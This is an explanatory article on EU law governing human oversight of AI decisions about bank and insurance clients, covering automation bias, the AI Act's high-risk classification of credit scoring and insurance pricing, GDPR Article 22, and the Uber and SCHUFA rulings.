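# Human oversight of AI decisions that affect clients under EU law

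## Oversight, automation bias and the EU rules in outline

European Union law requires people to oversee certain AI systems that affect individuals through outputs such as credit scores or life insurance prices. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. A firm may well need both an employee who checks every case before the client hears anything and a team that monitors the error rate over thousands of cases and can switch the system off.

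Most of the EU rules on human oversight of AI decisions are in the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The GDPR is its general data protection law and has applied since May 2018. Both depend on people noticing when a machine has got a case wrong, and psychologists have known since the 1990s that people often don't.

### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

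Suppose a lender receives 10,000 consumer loan applications a month. An AI system scores each applicant on how likely they are to repay. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, drafts the letter telling the client the outcome. An employee signs off on both the score and the letter.

The score may be wrong because it is based on a debt that the applicant paid off two years ago, or on the record of someone with the same name. The letter may be well written but give a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

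The volume of applications matters as much as the errors. Ten thousand applications a month come to nearly 500 each working day. If an employee spends three minutes checking each file, including the score and letter, the lender needs 500 hours of checking a month, or between three and four full-time people. At ten minutes a file, it needs eleven or twelve. If 3 in 100 scores are wrong, the employee will see 97 sound scores for every 3 that need action. These numbers are invented, but any lender that buys an AI system to save time faces a similar problem.

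The AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If the lender buys its score from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender whose own data team built the score is both. The reviewer is the person the lender assigns to check the output and who can change or reject it. Someone who may look at the score but cannot depart from it is not a reviewer in this sense. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation, and it may be wrong.

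There is nothing exotic about such a lender. In the European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026), the authority, an EU agency that helps write and align the rules for banks, put the share of banks using AI at 99%. That covers the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and it is 26 percentage points more than in 2023, when the share must have been about 73%. A year earlier, the authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) had 92% of EU banks deploying AI and the other 8% testing it or talking about it. Its list of uses included credit scoring and the profiling of customers by their behaviour or credit history. (Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person.)

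The 99% figure covers AI of any kind, so it does not measure how many banks use a model to score loan applicants or how many have a person check the result.

The figures on generative AI are more relevant to the letter. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use it, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The article covered a speech in Frankfurt by Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, who described most current uses as limited in their autonomy and added that AI agents, which pursue a goal with little human direction, are starting to take on more discretion. The EBA also warned that banks depend on a small number of technology providers. If many lenders buy the same score, a flaw in it affects clients at all of them, and each lender's reviewers have to catch it separately.

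### Two ways to trust a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It produces what psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission.

In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from a machine. For example, a lender's system rates a nurse with steady pay as a poor risk because the credit file has mixed up two people, and the reviewer signs the refusal even though the nurse's payslips are in the folder. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the system puts warnings on doubtful applications but not on one with a forged payslip. A reviewer who might have spotted the forgery without the system sees no warning and approves the loan.

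Both can also happen with the letter. A reviewer may approve an interest rate that the model got wrong, or fail to notice that the draft omits the deadline for a complaint.

A lender has to reduce each type of error differently. Commission errors arise where the machine has given advice, so the lender can ask reviewers to test that advice against the file. Even careful reviewers will never find omission errors if they open only the flagged cases, because these errors arise where the machine has flagged nothing.

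Research on automation bias began in aviation. By the 1990s, computers on airliners flew much of the route and reported faults to the crew. The American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in 1996, worked with colleagues to test how professional pilots responded to these computers in a flight simulator. When the warning system reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm, pilots shut the engine down. When the automation failed without warning, for instance by not loading a new altitude correctly, pilots often missed the failure even though the right information was in front of them. In a later experiment, students who monitored gauges with a usually reliable aid missed events that students without the aid caught.

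The simulator results can't be used to estimate an error rate for a credit department, because loan officers don't face engine emergencies and usually have more than a few seconds to decide. But the results do show that training and professional responsibility don't make people immune to automation bias, and that an aid can leave its users worse at a task than they would be alone. EU legislators recognised this problem, and Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name.

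### One law for the system, another for the decision

The AI Act regulates AI systems and their use, while the GDPR regulates decisions about individual people. The AI Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, here meaning AI systems whose intended use the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, but not letter drafting as a separate use. Providers and deployers have these duties before any particular client is involved. The provider must build the scoring system so that people can oversee it, and the lender must assign oversight to people who are fit to do it.

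Article 22 of the GDPR protects clients by restricting solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A decision is solely automated if no person has a real influence on the outcome, even if someone formally signs it. The GDPR also covers the letter to the client because it contains personal data, even though it only reports the decision.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the new wording of Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, except for two provisions that let firms use personal data for narrow purposes, such as finding and correcting bias in a system.

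A lender can therefore satisfy one law and break the other. For example, a software company might build everything the AI Act demands into a credit-scoring system, including a screen that explains the score and a button to override it. If the lender is short of staff and gives its reviewers so many files that they press "confirm" every four seconds, its refusals may still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR. If a reviewer instead reads the file and makes up her own mind, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but all the AI Act's requirements for the system and the firms behind it still apply.

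### What applies now and what comes later

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July 2026, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

| From | What applies | What it touches at the lender |
|---|---|---|
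| May 2018 | The GDPR, including Article 22 | Loan decisions and letters |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act bans on certain practices; the duty to support AI literacy | Training of reviewers |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models | The company behind the language model |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining AI Act rules, including transparency duties | Chatbots and AI-generated text |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August | The provider of the drafting tool |
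| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses | The credit score |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Nothing |

Almost all the transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date. According to the law firm Cooley's overview of the changes, these include the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes. Only the duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form was delayed, and only for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. They had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

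The AI literacy duty also applies to the lender today, for both tools, and is the closest thing in the AI Act to a current rule on reviewers' training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and the new Article 4 adds that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

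In the preamble to the amending regulation, Parliament and Council explained that they postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late, and because member states were late in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. They reasoned that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs by more than the date was worth. The European Commission had proposed a looser timetable in November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that the Commission wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that the standards were available. Parliament and Council both rejected this and set a fixed date, so the duties begin on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

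For a good many lenders the new date may matter less than another provision, Article 111(2). A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the AI Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. What counts is when the provider first placed that type and model on the market. A software company that sells one copy of its score in November 2027 may go on selling the same score in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, provided that it leaves the design alone. (Public authorities get less room: systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

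It is hard to predict how long that exemption will last in practice. Credit scoring models become less accurate as wages, prices and borrowing habits change, so lenders retrain them. After the deadline, the provider and lender will have to assess whether each retraining counts as a significant change. The GDPR has no such exemption for old systems, and until December 2027 it is the main EU law relevant to whether a person really decided on a loan.

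### One standard out of many

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European standards bodies draft these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then references them in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

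The Commission asked for the standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have since published one standard, as they announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. European Parliament Research notes that the rest were still in development that month. They include the standard on human oversight.

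EN 18286 helps the software company that sells the credit score organise its work. The standard is not written for a lender that only buys the score, and the supplier's quality management does not determine how many files a reviewer can check in an hour or what the screen should show before the score appears.

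## Working out whether a tool is high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so a lender or insurer first has to know which of its tools are high-risk. The provider is formally responsible for classifying a system before putting it on the market, and national authorities can check the result. For tools such as credit-scoring software, the provider compares the system's intended purpose with the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, then checks whether an exemption in Article 6(3) applies.

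The fullest guide to these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The original deadline was 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission took comments until 23 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it should record its reasons.

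### What the provider says the system is for

The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a company advertises its software for scoring loan applicants, credit scoring is part of the intended purpose, whatever the contract calls the product. Scoring need not be the main purpose. According to the European Commission, one listed use among several is enough, even if no customer has started using the system.

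This causes problems for general-purpose tools such as the language model that drafts the lender's letters. If a provider presents its assistant as fit for any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider cannot rely on terms of service that ban credit scoring if its sales demonstration shows the assistant assessing a borrower. A strict reading could make a great many chatbots high-risk, since almost any of them will assess a loan application if a user pastes one in.

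The lender can also make a tool high-risk by changing its purpose. If it takes a drafting tool that is not high-risk and sets it up to judge applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1).

A tool can be high-risk only if it is an AI system, which roughly means a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A fixed rule that rejects every applicant under 18 is not an AI system because it infers nothing. Whether some statistical models qualify is less clear, and the answer matters a lot to insurers.

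### Credit scores: point 5(b)

Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts, and lists specific uses within each. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a legal measure the AI Act empowers it to adopt under set conditions. Point 5 covers essential services and contains the two entries that matter most to clients of banks and insurers.

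Point 5(b) covers AI systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Creditworthiness is a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. A credit score is any representation of creditworthiness, so a green, amber or red label qualifies, as does a number.

Natural persons are individuals, as opposed to companies, so a model that uses only company accounts is outside point 5(b). The Commission takes the same view of an assessment of an owner who personally backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The position of sole traders is less clear. The Commission counts them as natural persons even in their business dealings, but it also gives the example of a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business and is outside point 5(b) if it uses only business data.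 Sole traders generally owe their business debts personally, so it is hard to see how a lender would separate business data from personal data.

The Commission also reads point 5(b) as limited to essential services. These include ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and card limits, as well as housing, electricity and phone contracts, but not travel loans, premium credit cards or borrowing to trade securities. A provider that wants to rely on this exclusion has to show that its system is solely for non-essential products. If a lender uses the same score for home repair loans and holiday loans, the score is high-risk.

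Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. A model that does only this is outside point 5(b), but it is high-risk if the bank also intends it to score applicants.

### Life and health insurance: point 5(c)

Point 5(c) covers AI systems for risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons in life and health insurance. Although the Act joins the two uses with "and", the European Commission considers a system covered if it is used for either one, because a risk assessment alone can lead an insurer to refuse someone.

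Risk assessment here means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, or to set its terms, such as exclusions and deductibles. Pricing means the methods and criteria that determine the premium, whether for an individual or a group. For example, a system that predicts a group's yearly medical costs is high-risk if the insurer uses that figure to calculate the group's premium.

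Point 5(c) covers long-term care insurance and credit life insurance (which pays off a loan if the borrower dies), but not motor or home insurance. A lender that arranges credit life insurance along with a loan may therefore be dealing with two high-risk systems for one client. Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection, so a system that prices health cover and also flags suspected fraud is still high-risk. A fraud tool falls outside point 5(c) only if it is a separate system.

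### Adding a reviewer does not change the class

The Commission treats a credit-scoring tool as high-risk even if its score only advises a lender's reviewer, who signs off on every refusal. The classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which is to evaluate creditworthiness whether a person or a computer acts on the score.

The Commission adds that the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. If a provider could avoid the high-risk classification by promising oversight, it would also avoid the rules that make oversight compulsory and define what it must achieve. Research on automation bias supports the same conclusion, because a reviewer who tends to follow the score does little to reduce its influence.

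Human involvement can still be evidence of what the system does. If a person carries out the whole assessment and the software only files the documents, that division of labour helps the provider show that the software's task is minor. The Act's exemptions address such tasks.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts systems that match a listed use but do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider needs to meet only one of four conditions, but the European Commission says these conditions must be read narrowly.

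A system may perform a narrow procedural task, which at the lender could mean sorting incoming files into payslips, bank statements and identity papers, or finding duplicates. Ranking the same files by usefulness would not count as a narrow procedural task, because it influences what the reviewer considers.

The tool may improve the result of work a person has already finished. For example, after a loan officer decides a case and writes down her reasons, the tool may make the text clearer. It must not change her conclusion or the client's legal or economic position.

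The tool may compare finished decisions with earlier ones and flag departures from the usual pattern. It may not propose a new outcome, and a person has to examine the case properly before changing anything.

Finally, it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating documents. The Commission looks at the role the output plays, so a recommendation does not qualify merely because it comes before the decision. A tool that finds the lender's policy on part-time income supplies information that would be the same for any part-time applicant, but a tool that reports that this applicant's income is too unstable for the loan has evaluated the case. The reviewer then has a conclusion to accept or reject, and the Commission regards such an output as decisive even though a person takes the final step.

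Tools that summarise documents are borderline cases. In its examples on public benefits, the Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports. Here a human check does help to take a system out of the high-risk class. But if the handler never opens the report, a summary that omits a diagnosis can lead to a refusal just as a bad score can. The provider can tell handlers to read the originals, but it usually won't know whether they do.

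None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Since AI is always automated, the provider only has to check whether the system uses personal data and is meant to evaluate something about the person, such as their health or economic situation. Predicting from someone's payment history whether they will repay is profiling, but grouping clients by age is not necessarily profiling.

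The exemptions are meant for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision, so it makes sense that the rule denies them to systems that judge the client. In practice, the exemptions are of little use for the credit score itself and matter mainly for the tools around it.

A tool also loses the exemption if it profiles employees. The Commission concludes that this applies to a recruitment tool that checks for departures from past hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters. The same would apply to a tool that checks a lender's finished loan decisions for inconsistencies and also rates individual loan officers.

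Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons before marketing the system and register it in an EU database, where a lender can look it up before buying. The July 2026 amendment reduced the information they must register but kept both duties. An authority that disagrees with a provider's assessment can order it to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid them.

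### Eight tools

The table applies these rules to tools that a bank or insurer might use. The first seven answers follow the Commission's text and examples, while the answer on letter drafting is an inference from its general principles.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage scoring | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness for an essential service, and it profiles | Scoring only companies |
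| Score sold by a credit agency | Yes | The agency and the firm that decides need not be the same | Selling it solely for non-essential products, such as travel loans |
| Stand-alone loan pricing | No | Point 5(b) does not list pricing, even if the tool uses a credit score | Scoring and pricing in one integrated process |
| Fraud detection in loan applications | No | Point 5(b) excludes it, even if the result later feeds the score | Making the assessment of ability to repay the main use |
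| Motor insurance pricing | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health | Using the tool for life or health cover as well |
| Health claims handling | No | It checks a claim against the policy and does not assess or price the client's risk | Using claims to reassess the client's risk or premium |
| Complaint handling | No | It belongs to a separate stage after the decision | Scoring the client again |
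| Letter-drafting assistant | No | It puts a finished decision into words | Recommending an outcome or feeding into the decision |

### Where the line is open to dispute

Health claims are the hardest of the eight to explain to a client. An insurer's system is high-risk when it helps decide whether to cover someone, but not when it helps decide whether to pay for their operation. The Commission concedes that claims systems may affect a client's enjoyment of the insurance. Its definition of risk assessment also includes decisions on whether to "deliver" insurance services, and paying a claim could well count as delivery.

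In its response of 14 July 2026, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, the Actuarial Association of Europe objected that a refused claim can hurt a person as much as an exclusion written into the policy at the start. It asked the Commission to explain the difference in treatment and to consider adding claims systems to Annex III where automated decisions materially affect access to benefits. It suggested the same for fraud systems that can put people on shared industry blacklists.

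The Commission has the better argument on the wording. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing, while a claims system is typically used to determine whether the insured event happened and whether the policy covers it. But this leaves a gap in protection that guidelines cannot close.

Loan pricing raises a similar problem. A ruinous interest rate may shut a client out as effectively as a refusal, yet point 5(b) does not mention pricing, whereas point 5(c) does. Pricing is also difficult to separate from evaluating creditworthiness, because a tool usually needs some estimate of default risk to set an individual's rate. The Commission leaves a pricing tool outside the high-risk class if it takes that estimate from a separate score, but a tool that makes the estimate itself is evaluating creditworthiness.

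A provider might respond by selling the score and the pricing tool as two products. The score would still be high-risk, but the pricing tool might not be. To prevent circumvention, the Commission treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. It is unclear how this fits with the Commission's exclusion of stand-alone pricing, for example when the score and the rate appear together on the loan officer's screen.

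The rule on combined systems also affects the letter. Suppose the software company sells a package that scores the applicant and drafts the letter. If the drafting module runs only after the reviewer has decided, and its output doesn't feed back into the assessment, there is a good case for treating it as separate. But if the package shows the reviewer a score and a finished refusal letter before she has opened the file, the letter gives her reasons to agree with the score. The two outputs then plausibly influence the decision together, and the whole package is high-risk, even if the drafting module could have qualified for an exemption on its own. The Commission applies the same approach to AI agents that pass work to one another.

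### What actuaries and pension funds want changed

Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the actuaries' position, writes that the guidelines will decide whether life and health pricing models come under the high-risk rules. The models that worry actuaries most are generalised linear models, which insurers have used for decades. Such a model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of factors. In the version known as logistic regression, the probability *p* of an event, such as a death within the year, satisfies

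log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the person, such as age or whether they smoke, and each *b* is a weight that the actuary estimates from past data. A generalised additive model replaces some of the straight-line terms with curves, so that risk can rise slowly until age 50 and faster afterwards. In both models, an actuary can see how much each factor contributed.

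The EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, took up the issue in April in its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation proposal* (2026). According to the Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call to clarify the application of the AI* (2026), EIOPA asked legislators to exclude both kinds of model from the high-risk class in life and health insurance, provided that people supervise them. EIOPA wrote to the Commission again on 10 July, two days after the date of the amending regulation, in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The actuaries were still asking for the exclusion on 14 July.

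One of the actuaries' arguments is that these models are not AI systems. They cite the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, under which, they say, such methods generally do not go beyond basic data processing. If that were settled, nobody would need a special exclusion. The Commission's draft also suggests otherwise, since its example of a high-risk life insurance system relies on mortality tables, one of the oldest actuarial tools. The argument would have large effects in lending too, where logistic regression is a standard way to build a credit score, and where even a transparent formula gives the wrong answer if the credit file has mixed up two people.

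The Actuarial Association of Europe also wants a system's risk class to depend on how autonomous it is and how well people oversee it. Under EU insurance law, actuaries already validate, challenge and adjust the output of models before insurers use it. The association proposes that their sign-off count as meaningful human oversight, both for the oversight requirement in Article 14 and the exemptions in Article 6(3).

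The proposal conflicts with the Commission's rule that having a reviewer does not change a tool's class, so it does not support an exemption. The exemptions also exclude tools that profile people, and the association accepts that individual pricing models plausibly do. The proposal has more merit under Article 14, where expert scrutiny of a model is clearly useful. But an actuary can approve a sound pricing model without seeing that an applicant's medical record was entered wrongly.

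The association has a stronger argument against the distinction between types of insurance. It notes that the same model, applied to the same risk, may count as high-risk under one legal form of policy but not under another. It would prefer a test based on the risk the insurer actually assesses.

The Commission's guidelines extend point 5(c) to personal pension products where these can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents national associations of pension funds, asked the Commission to delete this passage because the Act names only life and health insurance, and guidelines may not add to that list. This is a strong objection, especially as the Commission itself calls the list exhaustive. PensionsEurope argues that if pensions carry comparable risks, the Commission should use the procedure for amending Annex III. The actuaries did not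 oppose covering pensions, but they asked the Commission to define which products it means.

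## When a person's part in a decision counts in law

Adding a human reviewer does not change a credit-scoring system's risk class under the AI Act, but it can take a loan refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the reviewer actually makes the decision. Data protection authorities' guidelines and a few court rulings indicate when a reviewer has done so.

Article 22(1) gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition rather than a right that clients have to invoke, so a lender can breach it even if none of its applicants knows about it.

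### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court interprets the word broadly. Even the model that drafts the lender's letters can make a decision. Suppose the lender connects the model to its inbox, and a client who has lost her job asks to skip two payments. If the model replies that this is impossible and nobody at the lender looks at her request, the reply is a decision.

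The effect on the client must be legal or similarly significant. Rejecting an insurance claim has a legal effect because it determines what the insurer will pay under the contract. A loan refusal is harder to call a legal effect, since nobody has a general right to a loan, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

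Article 22 can therefore cover tools that are not high-risk under the AI Act. Software that rejects health insurance claims or sets the interest rate on a loan may make decisions with serious effects, and the GDPR does not limit Article 22 to a list of uses.

On a plain reading, Article 22 also covers decisions in the client's favour. Many lenders would like to approve the easy cases automatically and send only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. But an automatic approval still creates a contract, with years of repayments, so it would need one of the exceptions below. Few clients will complain about an approval unless they later can't repay the loan.

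### Three exceptions and their price

A firm may leave a decision entirely to a machine only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the client, EU or national law authorises it, or the client has given explicit consent.

Most lenders would want to rely on the contract exception, but it requires full automation to be "necessary". In guidelines revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted this strictly, saying that full automation is not necessary if the firm has another effective way to reach the same goal that intrudes less on privacy. They accepted that a large number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications. The lender in this example would need three or four full-time employees to check every file for three minutes, so it would struggle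 to argue that it has no alternative. A shop that offers credit at the checkout has a better case, because the customer expects an answer within seconds.

Consent must be freely given, but an applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing to an automated decision has little choice. A lender that relies on consent should therefore offer anyone who declines a decision by a human reviewer, and needs enough staff to do so.

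Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let clients obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the firm relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A later section covers how clients use these rights. Because human intervention comes after the automated decision, it does not make that decision a human one, and a lender that offers it still needs an exception.

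A life insurer faces a further restriction because it uses health data, which the GDPR treats as a special category. An automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An insurer that prices policies from medical answers therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone.

### What makes a review meaningful

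The exceptions matter less to a firm whose reviewers really decide. The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines contain the standard test of whether they do. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party and brings together the national authorities, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018. They are not binding, but authorities and courts use them.

Under the guidelines, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

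Authority requires a practical ability to reverse decisions as well as an override button. If a reviewer at the lender can confirm a refusal with one click but needs two signatures from her manager to reverse it, she has formal authority but a strong reason not to use it. Competence means she can tell a sound score from an unsound one, which takes some knowledge of lending and of how this particular system fails.

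The requirement to consider all the relevant data is the hardest to meet when there are many decisions to review. In the guidelines' example, the machine in effect makes a recommendation, which a person reviews alongside other factors before deciding. At the lender, those factors might be the payslips in the folder or a letter proving the applicant paid off the old debt. A reviewer who sees only the score, and perhaps a summary the same software wrote, has no other evidence to weigh against the score.

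None of this requires reviewers to disagree with the system often. If most scores are sound, even a perfect reviewer will confirm nearly all of them, so a high rate of agreement proves little. But a month with no overrides would suggest that the lender's reviewers were missing errors, because at the error rate assumed earlier they should have had about 300 wrong scores to find.

The guidelines also tell firms to use the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data to record how far people are involved in decisions and at what stage, which matters if there is a dispute.

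The Dutch data protection authority built on this test in 2025, when it consulted on practical guidance for meaningful human intervention. It grouped its advice under people, technology and design, process, and governance, and noted that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the outcome. This shifts the focus from the reviewer to her employer. A lender that hires experienced loan officers and gives them full authority can still end up with token reviews if it expects them to check 120 files an hour.

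A conscientious reviewer may have the authority and knowledge she needs and read the file, but still be swayed by the score because of automation bias. Her review probably counts under the guidelines' criteria, but they don't settle whether she actually influences the result. That depends on her behaviour, which can't be determined from her powers alone.

### The Uber drivers

A Dutch case shows how a court may apply the test. Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud among drivers, and it had permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal whom it accused of fraud. The drivers denied the fraud and argued that a machine had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialised team investigated such cases and closed an account only if two employees agreed.

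The Amsterdam District Court accepted that explanation in March 2021. If two people had to agree, it reasoned, the decision was not solely automated. (The software could also block an account temporarily on its own, but the court did not think a short block serious enough for Article 22.)

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about the permanent deactivations, finding that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge its employees had, and no employee had discussed the accusation with the driver in person. The court treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions, and their effect was serious because a driver who loses an account also loses the income from it. Uber therefore owed the drivers information about the logic behind the decisions.

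Both courts considered the same two-person procedure. The district court accepted a description of it, while the appeal court wanted proof of what the two people had contributed. The appeal ruling does not bind courts outside the Netherlands, and a fraud accusation is more personal than a credit score. Still, a lender whose only evidence is a policy document and reviewers' initials would be in much the same position as Uber. Its case would be stronger with records of what the reviewer opened, what she noted and when she departed from the score.

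### The SCHUFA case: when the score is the decision

Uber both ran the software and employed the reviewers. In lending, one firm often produces the score and another refuses the loan. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but it refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It added that it only informs its customers, who make the decisions. She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined to act. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden,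 which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice held that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that a person will pay, if the firm receiving this figure "draws strongly" on it in starting, carrying out or ending a contract with that person.

The Court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could treat its score as mere preparation and would not have to explain the logic behind it to the client. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duty to explain it on the agency.

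The agency therefore needs one of the three exceptions for its own scoring. A provision on scoring in German data protection law might have supplied one, but the Court shared the Wiesbaden judges' doubts about whether the provision was compatible with EU law and left that question to them.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court did not define the phrase. It based its answer on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a consumer with too low a score was refused a loan in almost all cases. Reliance that leads to refusal nearly every time is therefore strong enough, but the judgment does not settle whether refusal in 80% or 60% of cases would be.

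The percentage of low-scoring applicants a bank refuses may be the wrong measure of how much it relies on the score. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with a low score. At the first, software closes the file as soon as the score arrives. At the second, reviewers read payslips and bank statements and conclude 95 times that the applicant can't afford the loan. The refusal rates are identical because an accurate score reflects the same facts that a good reviewer considers, but only the first bank relies strongly on the score.

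Finding out whether the score or the reviewers determine the outcomes requires changing the score while keeping the file the same. The banks could give their reviewers the same 100 files twice, once with a low score and once with a middling one, and count how many outcomes change. If 90 change, the score determines the outcomes, whereas if only 5 change, the reviewers do. The Court did not ask for such an experiment, and a client could not run one.

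A lender may also rely on automation in one direction only, by automatically refusing everyone below a cut-off while reviewers study all the other applications carefully. Its staff then influence thousands of decisions a month, but none of the automatic refusals. Article 22 protects each applicant as an individual, so the review of other applications does not count as human involvement in the decision to refuse her.

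The lender holds most of the evidence of how heavily it relies on a score, since it knows its cut-offs and can count its overrides. The client sees only the refusal, and the credit agency may not even learn what happened to the application. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually the sole deciding factor. That may well be true, but the Court's test is strong reliance, and a lender can rely strongly on a score while also considering other factors.

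This puts the agency in an odd legal position, because it may send the same score to two banks and take a decision about the client in only one case, depending on how heavily each bank then relies on it. An agency could ask its customers to promise not to rely heavily on the score, but the promise would be weak evidence of what their loan officers do. The GDPR requires firms to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so an agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 should also ask for figures on how often loan officers override the score.

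It is less clear whether the reasoning extends to a lender that builds its own score. Such a lender holds both the score's logic and the loan file, and the client can question it about either, so the gap that concerned the Court doesn't exist. A court would probably look at the lender's whole process and ask, as in the Uber case, what the reviewer contributed.

The table applies the guidelines and the two cases to arrangements the lender might choose. The answers are inferences, and a court could reach different ones for the middle rows.

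| Arrangement | Solely automated? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses and sends the letter | Yes | No person takes part |
| The system refuses below a cut-off, and reviewers decide the rest | Yes, below the cut-off | No person influences those refusals |
| An employee confirms a refusal every four seconds | Yes | She cannot have considered the file |
| Two employees must agree, but nobody records what they check | Probably | The lender cannot show that they contributed anything |
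| A reviewer sees only the score and the system's own summary | Probably | She has nothing to weigh the score against |
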